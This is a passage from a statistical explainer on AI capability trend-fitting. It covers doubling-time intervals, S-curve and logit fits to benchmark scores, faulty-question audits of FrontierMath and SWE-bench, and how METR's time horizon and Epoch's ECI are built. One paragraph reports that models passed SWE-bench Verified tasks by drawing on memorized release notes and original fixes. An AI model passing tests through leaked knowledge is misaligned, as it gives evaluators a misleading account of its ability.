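4. Sort the slopes, take the 2.5th, 50th and 97.5th percentiles, and convert these three into doubling times.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of whether companies now build software they used to buy, resamples AI models 10,000 times to put 90% bands (5th to 95th percentile) around its extensions of METR's trend. The paper states that these bands reflect variation across the selected AI models but leave out the uncertainty in METR's choice of tasks.

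The bootstrap needs a reasonable number of points. Five AI models allow only 3,125 ordered resamples, so all of them can be checked. Five of these contain only one AI model and have no slope. The middle 95% of the rest give doubling times from 89 to 165 days, compared with 124 to 193 from the t distribution. The lower end of the bootstrap interval is so low because a third of the resamples leave out GPT-4, and most of those give steeper lines. The upper end is also lower, partly because the percentile method doesn't correct for how imprecisely the scatter is estimated from five points. The t-based interval is the better choice here if its assumptions are roughly true.

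### A published table of doubling times

O'Neill and colleagues used the direct method on a large scale. For each fitted line, they divided ln 2 by the slope, then did the same with both ends of the slope's 95% interval. Their published table has 12 rows, and five of them appear below, with growth factors added.

| Series | Points | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval (months) | Growth per year |
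|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier AI models | 47 | 5.3 | 5.1 to 5.5 | 4.5- to 5.1-fold |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 32 | 6.8 | 6.0 to 7.8 | 2.9- to 4.0-fold |
| Private investment in AI robotics | 7 | 9.5 | 6.1 to 21.9 | 1.5- to 3.9-fold |
| Installed NVIDIA computing power | 24 | 9.8 | 9.5 to 10.1 | 2.3- to 2.4-fold |
| AI patents granted | 14 | 30.4 | 26.7 to 35.3 | 1.3- to 1.4-fold |

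Readers can check such intervals from the R-squared and the number of points alone. Combining the formulas for s, Sxx and R-squared gives

(standard error of b) / b = √((1/R² − 1) / (n − 2)).

For training compute, R-squared is 0.98 and n is 47, so the slope's relative standard error is 2.1% and its 95% interval extends about 4.3% either side of the estimate. Dividing the doubling time of 5.3 months by 1.043 and by 0.957 gives 5.1 and 5.5 months, which matches the published interval. The delta method would give the same figures to one decimal place. For robotics investment, the slope's interval extends about 57% either side, and the delta method would give roughly 4 to 15 months instead of 6.1 to 21.9.

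The filters kept only fits with an R-squared of at least 0.5, a positive doubling time, positive interval limits and an interval narrower than twice the doubling time. This left 158 of 298 variables. The width rule means that the slope's interval must extend less than about 62% of the estimate either side, and robotics investment only just passes. The filters make sense for choosing series that grow exponentially, but they also remove every case in which the doubling time has no upper limit. Someone who saw only the finished table would therefore overestimate how often such fits produce a usable interval.

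One row in the full table is a halving time. The size of the smallest AI model that scores above 60% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, has been halving every 3.3 months. This estimate is based on five data points and has an interval of 2.5 to 5.1 months.

Because growth compounds, a modest uncertainty about the doubling time becomes a large uncertainty about later growth. O'Neill and colleagues extend a doubling time of about 7 months to conclude that AI systems will be over 1,000 times as capable within six years. Their interval for the doubling time of the 80% time horizon runs from 6.0 to 7.8 months. Over the same six years, a doubling time of 6.0 months would give 4,100-fold growth, and one of 7.8 months would give 600-fold growth. Both figures assume that the trend continues unchanged.

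### What the interval leaves out

The interval of 5.1 to 5.5 months reflects how far 47 AI models scatter around one straight line. It covers random measurement errors and real differences between models, as long as these are independent. It applies to the average pace from September 2010 to August 2024, so it can't show whether compute was growing faster or slower than that at the end of the period. It also holds only if the analyst included the right models.

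When errors persist from one point to the next, the formula understates the uncertainty. NVIDIA's installed computing power is a running total, so each quarter's figure contains nearly all of the previous one, which makes the series smooth. The fit's R-squared rounds to 1.00, but 24 quarterly totals hold less information than 24 independent measurements, so the interval of 9.5 to 10.1 months is probably too narrow. *The Customer Is the Builder* handles a similar problem in its monthly counts of new software packages by using standard errors that allow for correlation over a full year.

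An error shared by all the AI models can shift the slope without increasing the scatter. METR's intervals account for some of this error because METR resamples the tasks. With the old suite, METR estimated a doubling time since 2023 of 165 days, with an interval of 129 to 211. The new suite's estimate of 131 days is barely inside that interval, even though the two suites share many tasks and the interval is meant to cover an entirely new set of tasks.

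Resampling tasks does not correct errors in the recorded length of each task. METR (2026) estimates that removing these errors might shorten the 50% horizons of frontier AI models by about 30%, though it could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. If all four 2025 horizons in the five-model example fell by 30% and GPT-4's stayed the same, the doubling time would rise from 151 to 165 days. The 2025 points would all move down together, so the error would be hard to detect from the residuals.

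A confidence interval for the slope cannot show whether a doubling reflects a large improvement. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI models, which suggests that some doublings are easy. The problem is sharper in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), which uses thousands of workers' evaluations of AI output on labour-market tasks. It estimates that the feasible task length doubles about every 2.7 months, with fairly tight confidence bands. But it also warns that if success hardly depends on task length, a tiny improvement produces an extremely short doubling time.

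Suppose that each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), by β, and that each year of progress raises them by δ. The task length at a fixed success rate then doubles every β/δ years. With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, the doubling time is six months, and the success rate on a given task rises from 50% to 73% in a year. With β = 0.05 and δ = 0.2, the doubling time is three months, but the success rate rises from 50% to 55%. The second trend has a shorter doubling time, which could also have a narrow interval, even though its success rate rises much less. For this reason, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* prefers to measure progress by the change in success rates over time.

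## How do you fit a trend to a percentage?

A straight line fitted to rising scores soon passes 100%, as it did for the invented AI models P, Q and R, and it falls below 0% if extended far enough back. An exponential curve stays above zero, but it also passes 100%, and it is steeper there than at any lower score.

In *The Shape of the Thing* (March 2026), the management professor Ethan Mollick argued that AI abilities were improving exponentially, and drew exponential curves through the scores on four benchmarks. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* critiques those charts. One of them shows GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 graduate-level science questions, with plotted scores from about 12% to about 94%. The exponential curve reaches 100% at the end of 2025, where the chart flattens it. The curve also overestimates the scores of all eight of the newest AI models, and residuals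 that fall mostly on one side like this show that it has the wrong shape.

An exponential curve can fit percentages closely and still pass 100%. GDPval, in which industry experts compare AI work with that of human professionals, has only five points on the chart, and the exponential curve passes close to all of them. The curve is at 87% on 5 March 2026 and doubles every 237 days, so it would reach 100% after 237 × log₂(100/87) ≈ 48 days, in late April.

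Scores flatten near 100% even when AI progress is steady, so the critique is right about the curves but goes too far in concluding that AI improvement itself is slowing. Mollick also acknowledged the limit, writing that the rapid gains continue "at least until they reach the top possible score". An exponential can be a good approximation while scores are very low, because the bottom of an S-curve is nearly exponential.

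### Log error, logit and S-curve

P, Q and R scored 60%, 80% and 90% in successive years. Suppose a fourth AI model scores 95% a year later.

| Year | Score | Points gained | Error rate | Odds of success | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | | 40% | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 80% | 20 | 20% | 4 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 90% | 10 | 10% | 9 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 95% | 5 | 5% | 19 | 2.94 |

With p as the score, written as a fraction, there are three common ways to fit such a series without breaking the upper limit.

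A line through the log error is log₂(1 − p) = a − bt. The fourth score continues the yearly halving of the error rate, so b is exactly 1. Using this line means assuming that half of the remaining tasks are solved each year, however few are left and however long they have gone unsolved. This is a strong assumption, and it is wrong if the last few tasks are much harder than the rest.

If the logit follows a straight line, ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + bt, the odds of success grow by the same factor every year. Here the odds grow by factors of 2.67, 2.25 and 2.11, so progress slows a little on this scale. Near 100%, the two scales agree because the odds are almost equal to 1 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the odds.

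A full S-curve adds a floor g and a ceiling m:

p = g + (m − g) / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))).

The midpoint t₀ is the date when the score is halfway between floor and ceiling, and k sets the steepness. With a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1, this is the logit line again. The S-curve claims that progress is steady on some underlying scale and that the test converts it into a limited range of scores. (Researchers also fit S-curves to pass rates against the logarithm of compute, as in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025).)

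Extending each fit beyond the four scores makes the differences clearer.

| Least-squares fit | Year −2 | Year −1 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line through the scores | 41% | 53% | 110% |
| Exponential through the scores | 47% | 55% | 116% |
| Line through the log error | −60% | 20% | 97.5% |
| Line through the logit | 23% | 41% | 97.9% |

The log-error line can't go above 100%, but it can go below 0%. Two years before the first score, it implies an error rate of 160%. It suits benchmarks on which AI models already do well. The logit line always stays between 0% and 100%. For the following year, the two forecasts differ by less than half a point, so new results on this benchmark would hardly help anyone choose between them.

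Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give a reason to expect an S-curve. They suppose that a score rises roughly in line with an AI model's capability, except when the benchmark is far too easy or far too hard for it, and they smooth the transitions between these ranges. Their equation is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α depends on how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If C rises steadily with time, the logit of the score does too.

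The slope of that logit line is α multiplied by the yearly gain in capability, so it depends on both the test and the pace of progress. A benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard has a large α, and scores rise quickly once AI models reach that level. A steeper logit line therefore doesn't necessarily mean that AI is improving faster in that subject. Indices that combine benchmarks have to estimate α separately for each benchmark.

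The equation also explains why gains in points shrink as scores approach 100%. A small gain in capability raises the score, p, in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a score of 50% and 0.0475 at 95%. The same gain therefore adds about a fifth as many points at 95% as at 50%.

### Guessing floors

On a four-option question, a random guess is right 25% of the time. An AI model that knows 20% of the answers and guesses the rest scores 20 + 0.25 × 80 = 40%. Without a correction for guessing, the logit understates early progress. If the share of answers an AI model knows doubles from 5% to 10%, its score rises only from 28.75% to 32.5%, and the logit of its score rises less than a quarter as much as the logit of the share it knows.

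Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) corrects for both floor and ceiling in its work on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of machine-learning tasks:

p′ = max(0, (p − guess) / (max − guess)).

In the example above, with a maximum of 100%, this gives (40 − 25)/(100 − 25) = 20%, the share of answers that the AI model knew. A raw score of 25% becomes 0%, and a score equal to the maximum becomes 100%.

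The outer max(0, …) handles AI models that score below chance, which isn't rare. GPQA Diamond has four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. The lowest score in Mollick's chart is about 12%, too far below that to be bad luck on 198 questions. Scores this low usually mean that an AI model failed to give answers in the required format, so a curve fitted through that point partly measures whether AI models follow the format.

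A rescaled score of 0% or 100% has no finite logit, so analysts must leave out AI models with those scores, adjust the scores slightly inwards, or fit the S-curve to the scores directly. Leaving out the models that score 0% removes the weakest ones, which usually makes the early trend look flatter than it was.

### Faulty questions

If a question has a wrong answer key, or a test rejects correct solutions, even a perfect AI model is marked wrong. Suppose such faults add 5 percentage points to every error rate in the worked series. The measured error rates are then 45%, 25%, 15% and 10%, and the number of halvings per year appears to fall from 0.85 to 0.74 to 0.58. The AI models' own errors still halve every year, but the constant 5 points make up a growing share of the total.

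Epoch's formula fixes this if the analyst knows the ceiling. With a ceiling of 95% and no guessing, the measured scores of 55%, 75%, 85% and 90% are 40, 20, 10 and 5 points below it, so the gap halves every year. But the result is very sensitive to the assumed share of faulty questions.

| Period | Assume 0% faulty | Assume 3% | Assume 5% (correct) | Assume 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 to 1 | 0.85 halvings | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
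| Year 1 to 2 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| Year 2 to 3 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.42 |

An error of 2 points makes a steady trend look like a slowdown or an acceleration. The effect is largest in the latest year, which is usually the one people care about.

### The audits of 2026

Benchmark maintainers have misjudged the share of flawed problems by far more than 2 percentage points. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious. According to a May 2026 notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

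According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the final figure was higher still, with the 12 June update addressing errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. If no AI model could get credit for a faulty problem, the maximum score on the old version was about 58%, rather than the 90% implied by Epoch's cautious assumption.

Correcting a benchmark's questions also makes new scores incomparable with old ones. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch's posts, reports that scores rose while rankings stayed broadly similar. Fitting one trend to both sets of scores would make that rise look like AI progress. Epoch AI avoids this in its capabilities index by treating the old and new versions as separate benchmarks. Someone fitting a trend to a single benchmark would have to retest the older AI models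 on the corrected problems.

OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, because progress on it had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. Most of the faulty problems had tests that required one particular way of writing the solution (35.5% of the 138) or checked for features missing from the problem description (18.8%).

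That is 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark, which suggests a ceiling of 83.6%. But the audit also found that models could pass problems they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning showed knowledge of release notes that named the parameter the hidden tests required. For some tasks, all the frontier models that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement, so some of this material was evidently in their training data.

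The estimated pace of progress over those six months therefore depends on which ceiling the analyst assumes. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% is 0.4 halvings of the error with a ceiling of 100%, and 1.7 with a ceiling of 83.6%. If the 31 tasks are among the 82 and the other 51 are out of reach, the ceiling is 89.8% and the rise is 0.7 halvings. None of these figures should count as a measurement of coding ability, since some of the gain may come from memorization. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

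OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation after an audit. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An automated review with human supervision found 200 broken tasks among the 731 public ones, and human engineers found 249. Yet the best pass rate had already risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, above the 70% ceiling one might infer from the 30% estimate. Some broken tasks have lax tests that accept incomplete fixes, and a capable AI model may guess an unstated requirement. The share of faulty tasks is therefore a poor estimate of the ceiling unless the auditors also record whether each fault causes right answers to fail or wrong ones to pass.

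### Why early scores can't reveal the ceiling

An analyst who doesn't know the ceiling can try to estimate it from the scores, along with the midpoint and the steepness. This rarely works before the scores pass the midpoint. Far below it, with a floor of zero, the S-curve is approximately

p ≈ m e^(−kt₀) e^(kt).

The early scores determine the growth rate k and the product m e^(−kt₀), but not the ceiling m and the midpoint t₀ separately. A curve with half the ceiling and an earlier midpoint can look almost identical at first.

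| Year | Ceiling 100%, midpoint at year 5 | Ceiling 50%, midpoint at year 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 11.9% | 10.7% |
| 4 | 26.9% | 21.2% |
| 5 | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| 8 | 95.3% | 48.8% |

Both curves have k = 1 per year. In year 3 they are 1.3 points apart, less than the random error of a 200-question test, and they end up almost a factor of two apart. Ho and colleagues meet the same difficulty with new benchmarks, where most scores lie on the flat part of the curve. They think their method probably overestimates how hard those benchmarks are. (S-curves fitted to time horizons also depend heavily on where the inflection point lies, a question that *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) takes up.)

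Passing the midpoint helps but doesn't guarantee a good estimate. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) fitted a straight line and two kinds of S-curve to the record scores on five benchmarks up to December 2025. One S-curve was the symmetric logistic above, and the other was a Gompertz curve, which approaches its ceiling more slowly than it leaves its floor. The paper chose between them by AIC, a measure that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters (lower is better).

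| Benchmark | Record scores | Best fit | AIC of best fit | AIC of straight line | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7 | Logistic | 25.9 | 27.0 | 94% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 8 | Logistic | 16.7 | 29.6 | 92% |
| HumanEval (coding) | 10 | Gompertz | 34.7 | 37.0 | 104% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 10 | Straight line | 43.5 | 43.5 | none |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9 | Straight line | 36.0 | 36.0 | none |

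Each S-curve has four parameters, which is a lot for 7 to 10 data points. On MMLU, the three candidates' AIC values are within about one unit of each other, so the data barely distinguish them. The fitted ceiling for HumanEval is above 100%, which is impossible, and the straight lines for GSM8K and MATH will also pass 100% if extended.

The estimated ceiling for GPQA Diamond, 92%, had the strongest support, but new AI models soon beat it. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, and Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* has three AI models between 94.7% and 95.5%. Under Epoch's formula, with a guessing rate of 25% and a maximum of 92%, Astra's rescaled score would be 106%, and the logit is undefined above 100%. The fitted ceiling evidently reflected how well the AI models of 2025 scored rather than a limit of the test.

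It is safer to set the floor and ceiling from outside information where possible. The number of answer options gives the floor, and an audit gives a range for the ceiling. The analyst then has to estimate only the midpoint and steepness, and can repeat the fit at both ends of the ceiling's range to see how much the steepness changes.

### Random error in a score

Even a benchmark without faults contains only a sample of the questions its makers could have asked. If an AI model would answer a share p of all such questions correctly, its score on n independent questions has a standard error of

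√(p(1 − p)/n).

For n = 200 and a score of 95%, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05/200) = 0.0154, or 1.5 points. The standard error in points is largest at 50% and shrinks towards either end, so a score of 95% is more precise in points than one of 60%. It is less precise on the log-error scale, because a small change in p changes ln(1 − p) by that amount divided by 1 − p, so the standard error becomes √(p/((1 − p)n)).

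| Score on 200 questions | Wrong answers | Standard error in points | Standard error in halvings | Standard error in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80 | 3.5 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 80% | 40 | 2.8 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 90% | 20 | 2.1 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 95% | 10 | 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.32 |

At 95% the whole measurement rests on ten wrong answers. Going 1.96 standard errors either side gives a range of 92% to 98%, or an error rate between 8% and 2%. That is a factor of four, equal to two years of progress if the error halves every year. (The symmetric interval is rough this close to 100%. The Wilson interval, which works better near the limits, runs from 91.0% to 97.3%.)

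This sampling noise alone gives the slope of an ordinary least-squares line through the four log errors a standard error of 0.14 halvings a year. The halving time of one year then has a 95% range of about 0.8 to 1.4 years, and 87% of the slope's variance comes from the newest score. Weighted least squares reduces the problem. With binomial noise only, the weight is proportional to (1 − p)/p, so the score of 60% counts almost 13 times as much as the score of 95%. AI models usually also scatter around the trend for other reasons, which makes those weights too extreme. Logistic regression is another solution. It fits the logit line directly to the numbers of right and wrong answers and can handle an AI model that gets all 200 right.

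The binomial formula is only an approximation. For Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 84.8% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, it gives a standard error of 2.6 points, the same as Epoch AI reports. For Qwen 3's score of 70.7%, it gives 3.2 points, while Epoch reports 2.7. Averaging several runs of each question can lower the error in this way, because it removes luck within each question, but it can't remove the luck of which questions are on the test. When two AI models answer the same questions, some of that luck cancels out of the difference between their scores. It doesn't cancel when an analyst takes logarithms of error rates to claim that one AI model makes half as many mistakes as another on science questions in general.

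### A short usable window

Floors make the lowest scores uninformative, and noise and faulty questions make the highest scores uninformative. If the useful range is 10% to 90%, it covers 4.4 logits. The worked series gains about 0.84 logits a year, so it would cross that range in a little over five years. SWE-Bench Pro scores rose much faster, from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That is a gain of 2.6 logits, and at that pace scores would cross the whole range in under 14 months. A trend fitted to a benchmark whose scores rise this fast can't show whether progress has been steady over several years, however many AI models take the test.

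*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes the same decline in terms of individual questions. AI models master the easy questions first, so fewer and fewer questions distinguish one model from another. On GPQA Diamond, the third-highest result that Artificial Analysis lists is 1 point, or about two questions, below the highest. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its top AI models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level any has reached. It compares the highest and fifth-highest scores on 60 language benchmarks and finds nearly half saturated, with higher rates among older ones. Keeping the test questions private made little difference, but benchmarks put together by experts were less prone to saturation.

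The share depends on how they measured noise. In the standard-error formula, they replaced the number of questions with its square root so that a few huge benchmarks would not dominate the results. This treats a 200-question test as if it had about 14 questions. The standard error at a score of 95% then rises from 1.5 to 5.8 points, so AI models more easily count as indistinguishable. When they used the actual number of questions instead, the ranking of benchmarks stayed similar (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five.

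Their definition also distinguishes saturation from stagnation, in which the top AI models are tied at a score well below the ceiling. Stagnation can end when a new training method arrives, as happened on some mathematics benchmarks. An S-curve fitted during stagnation would level off as if scores were approaching a ceiling, and so would predict almost no further improvement.

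## How are unbounded capability scales built, and how certain is each point?

A single benchmark stays useful for a few years at best, so long trends need a scale with no ceiling. METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's ECI are both built from the logistic S-curve, but METR measures task difficulty by how long people take, while Epoch AI infers it from the AI models' own scores. Each point on either trend chart is itself the result of a fit and has its own margin of error.

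### From pass rates to a time horizon

METR fits two regressions, one after the other. The first takes a single AI model and relates its success rate to task length:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task and p is the AI model's chance of success. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

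The same equation in terms of odds is p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and solving for t gives the 80% time horizon, h(1/4)^(1/β). For any other success rate p, the horizon is h(1/p − 1)^(1/β).

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* puts the typical slope on its software tasks at roughly 0.6. That figure is per doubling of task length, and the formula above uses natural logarithms, so β is 0.6/ln 2, or 0.87. The 80% horizon is then about a fifth of the 50% horizon, in line with the four- to sixfold gap in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. (Putting 0.6 straight into the formula would wrongly give a tenth.) For an AI model with a one-hour horizon, the curve looks like this:

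| Task length | 1 minute | 12 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 97% | 80% | 50% | 23% | 8% |

The current suite has 228 tasks: 66 that take people seconds, 157 longer software tasks and five research-engineering tasks rated at eight hours each. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it. METR notes that the arithmetic mean would be about 25% higher. It excludes failed attempts because, it says, people often failed for irrelevant reasons. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the tasks have no valid human time, and METR uses an expert's estimate for these.

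Many tasks are variations on one another, and METR groups them into about 80 families. It weights each task by 1 divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a task on its own, rather than 16 times.

The second regression is the least-squares line from the five-model example, with the logarithm of h plotted against release date. It uses one value of h per AI model and doesn't account for how precisely METR measured that value.

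The method works only if longer tasks are clearly harder for AI models. When METR tried it on other benchmarks, it excluded any on which more than half of the AI models had a slope below 0.25 per doubling. Video-MME, which asks questions about videos, failed this test. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.7% on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on those of 30 to 60 minutes, so its curve would not cross 50% until videos were more than 1,000 minutes long. That horizon would mostly reflect how little video length matters. The relationship can also weaken as AI models improve. This happened on GPQA Diamond, where the best models do about as well on slow questions as on quick ones.

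### From many benchmarks to an ECI score

The ECI uses the S-curve equation from the previous section, score = σ(α(C − D)). Capability C, difficulty D and slope α are all unknown, and Epoch AI estimates them together.

An invented example shows how this connects AI models that never took the same test. K scores 50% on an easy benchmark and L scores 88%. On a hard benchmark, L scores 12% and M scores 50%. If α is 1 on both, L is 2 units above K, because the logit of 88% is 2, and M is 2 units above L, so M is 4 units above K. But if α is 2 on the hard benchmark, M is only 1 unit above L. We can't tell which α is right from the scores of L and M alone, so each benchmark needs results from many AI models.

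In practice the data are sparse. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks in their fit, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

Even with complete data, the equation leaves two things open. Adding the same constant to every C and every D changes no predicted score. Nor does multiplying every C and D by some factor and dividing every α by it. The analyst has to fix the zero and the unit by convention, and Epoch AI does so with its two anchor models:

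ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet).

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian version, which produces a distribution of plausible values for each AI model instead of a single estimate. The published ECI is the mean of that distribution, and the 90% credible interval runs from its 5th to its 95th percentile. The anchors have no interval because they are defined as 130 and 150, and every other interval describes a position relative to them.

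Uncertainty about the gap between the anchors therefore affects every other model's score. Suppose a model is at 170, and the true gap between the anchors is 5% larger than estimated. The model's distance above GPT-5 then shrinks from 20 points to 19. Every other distance on the scale shrinks by the same proportion, so a slope in points per year also shrinks by 5%, but the ratio between two slopes stays the same.

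A single benchmark score gives a more precise estimate of an AI model's capability when the benchmark's slope, α, is steeper. Epoch AI compares ARC-AGI and WeirdML, which have the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80%. The same rise takes about 35 points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08. A random error of 10 percentage points in a score near 50% amounts to about 2 ECI points on ARC-AGI and 5 on WeirdML. Even a steep benchmark gives imprecise estimates near its ceiling, so Epoch only includes models with at least four scores between 10% and 90% after normalization.

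The estimated trend also depends on which benchmarks are included. Ho and colleagues refitted everything on 100 random selections of benchmarks, and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64 of their capability units per year. The confidence interval from the trend line itself was 0.45 to 0.67. So the choice of benchmarks contributes about as much uncertainty as the scatter of AI models around the line, and the usual interval doesn't include it.

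### Converting ECI points into doublings

The earlier conversion of 14 ECI points a year into a 130-day doubling time depends on a rule of thumb from Epoch AI's *FAQ* that 5 points roughly match one doubling of the time horizon.

A regression by Ho and colleagues shows how loose the link is. They took AI models that had both a capability score and a METR horizon, fitted a line to about 60% of them and kept the rest for checking. The result, with an R-squared of 0.85, was

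horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58).

Their list includes four of the AI models from the worked example. METR's measurements here come from the old task suite, which was in use at the time.

| AI model | C | Horizon from the formula | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 3.8 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 56 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 94 minutes |
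| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 138 minutes |

Each value is within a factor of about 1.5, which is decent for a formula that uses no timing data on the AI model itself. But the formula is too low for the two older AI models and too high for the two newer ones, so it implies 48-fold growth from GPT-4 to GPT-5, when METR measured 26-fold.

By this formula the horizon doubles every 0.188 units (ln 2 / 3.69). The frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year, which makes a doubling time of about 4 months. (The paper's main text gives about 5 months, but its footnote gives 4.)

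The formula can also check the 5-point rule. The anchors are 20 ECI points apart, and GPT-5 is 0.84 units above the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 0.68 above the October version. A doubling therefore corresponds to 4.5 points if the June version is the anchor, or 5.5 if the October version is. At 14 points a year, that gives a doubling time of 117 or 144 days. The 130-day figure is therefore uncertain by about two weeks in either direction, before allowing for any error in the 14 points or in the regression.

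### Resampling the tasks

METR gets the interval for each horizon from a bootstrap over tasks. In each round, it

1. draws task families at random, with replacement,
2. draws tasks from within each of those families,
3. draws attempts from within each of those tasks,
4. refits the success curve and records the horizon.

The interval covers the middle 95% of the recorded horizons. For the doubling time in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR used 10,000 such samples. The interval shows how the horizons might look if METR had chosen other tasks. Resampling the AI models would instead show how the trend might look if developers had released other models.

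The bootstrap needs these levels because results within a task family resemble one another, and repeated attempts at one task resemble one another even more. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of attempts in METR's data were all passes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. If the correlation between attempts were 0.5, for instance, eight attempts would carry as much information as 1.8 independent ones. A bootstrap that pooled all attempts would treat them as eight independent ones and produce an interval that was much too narrow.

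These intervals are wide, and METR insists that readers take them literally. On the old suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so the top was 11 times the bottom. On the enlarged suite, that ratio fell to about 4, so adding tasks narrows the interval. Even so, METR sees little point in caring whether an AI model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

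### Errors that all AI models share

The slope is more certain than these intervals suggest, because the AI models attempt the same tasks and therefore share much of the error.

Suppose the log horizon of each of the five AI models has a standard error of 0.5 doublings, close to what METR's intervals imply, and any two errors have the correlation in the left-hand column. The variance of the slope is then proportional to 1 minus that correlation.

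| Correlation between errors | Standard error of the average level | Standard error of the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 doublings | 9.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.39 doublings | 6.9% |
| 0.8 | 0.46 doublings | 4.4% |
| 1 | 0.50 doublings | 0% |

The more correlated the AI models' errors are, the less certain the level is and the more certain the slope. Averaging five models removes over half of the error in the level if their errors are independent, but none if the errors are fully shared, in which case the slope is exact.

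A bootstrap captures this cancellation only if each round uses the same resampled tasks for every AI model. METR's March 2026 note resamples tasks separately for each model. That works for a confidence interval on a single model's horizon, but the results can't be combined into an interval for the slope by treating the models' errors as independent.

The correlation is also unlikely to be equally strong for every pair of models. GPT-4's horizon depends mostly on tasks that take people minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6's on tasks that take hours, so if only the long tasks have the wrong lengths, only the newest points will move. METR argues that this wouldn't change the long-run doubling time much, because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, or 13 doublings. Getting the longest tasks wrong by a factor of two would therefore distort the whole trend by about 8%. The effect on the recent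 trend could be larger, because Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is only about 1.7 doublings above GPT-5's, and an error of one doubling would account for more than half of that. METR acknowledges that it could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025, because most of the longer tasks have no human baseline.

### How much the analyst's choices matter

In a March 2026 note, METR examined how the horizons change under other reasonable analysis choices. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest AI model at the time, was affected most.

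| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard logistic curve | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Standard curve, all tasks under 15 minutes counted as passed | about 9 hours |
| Adjusted for noise in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

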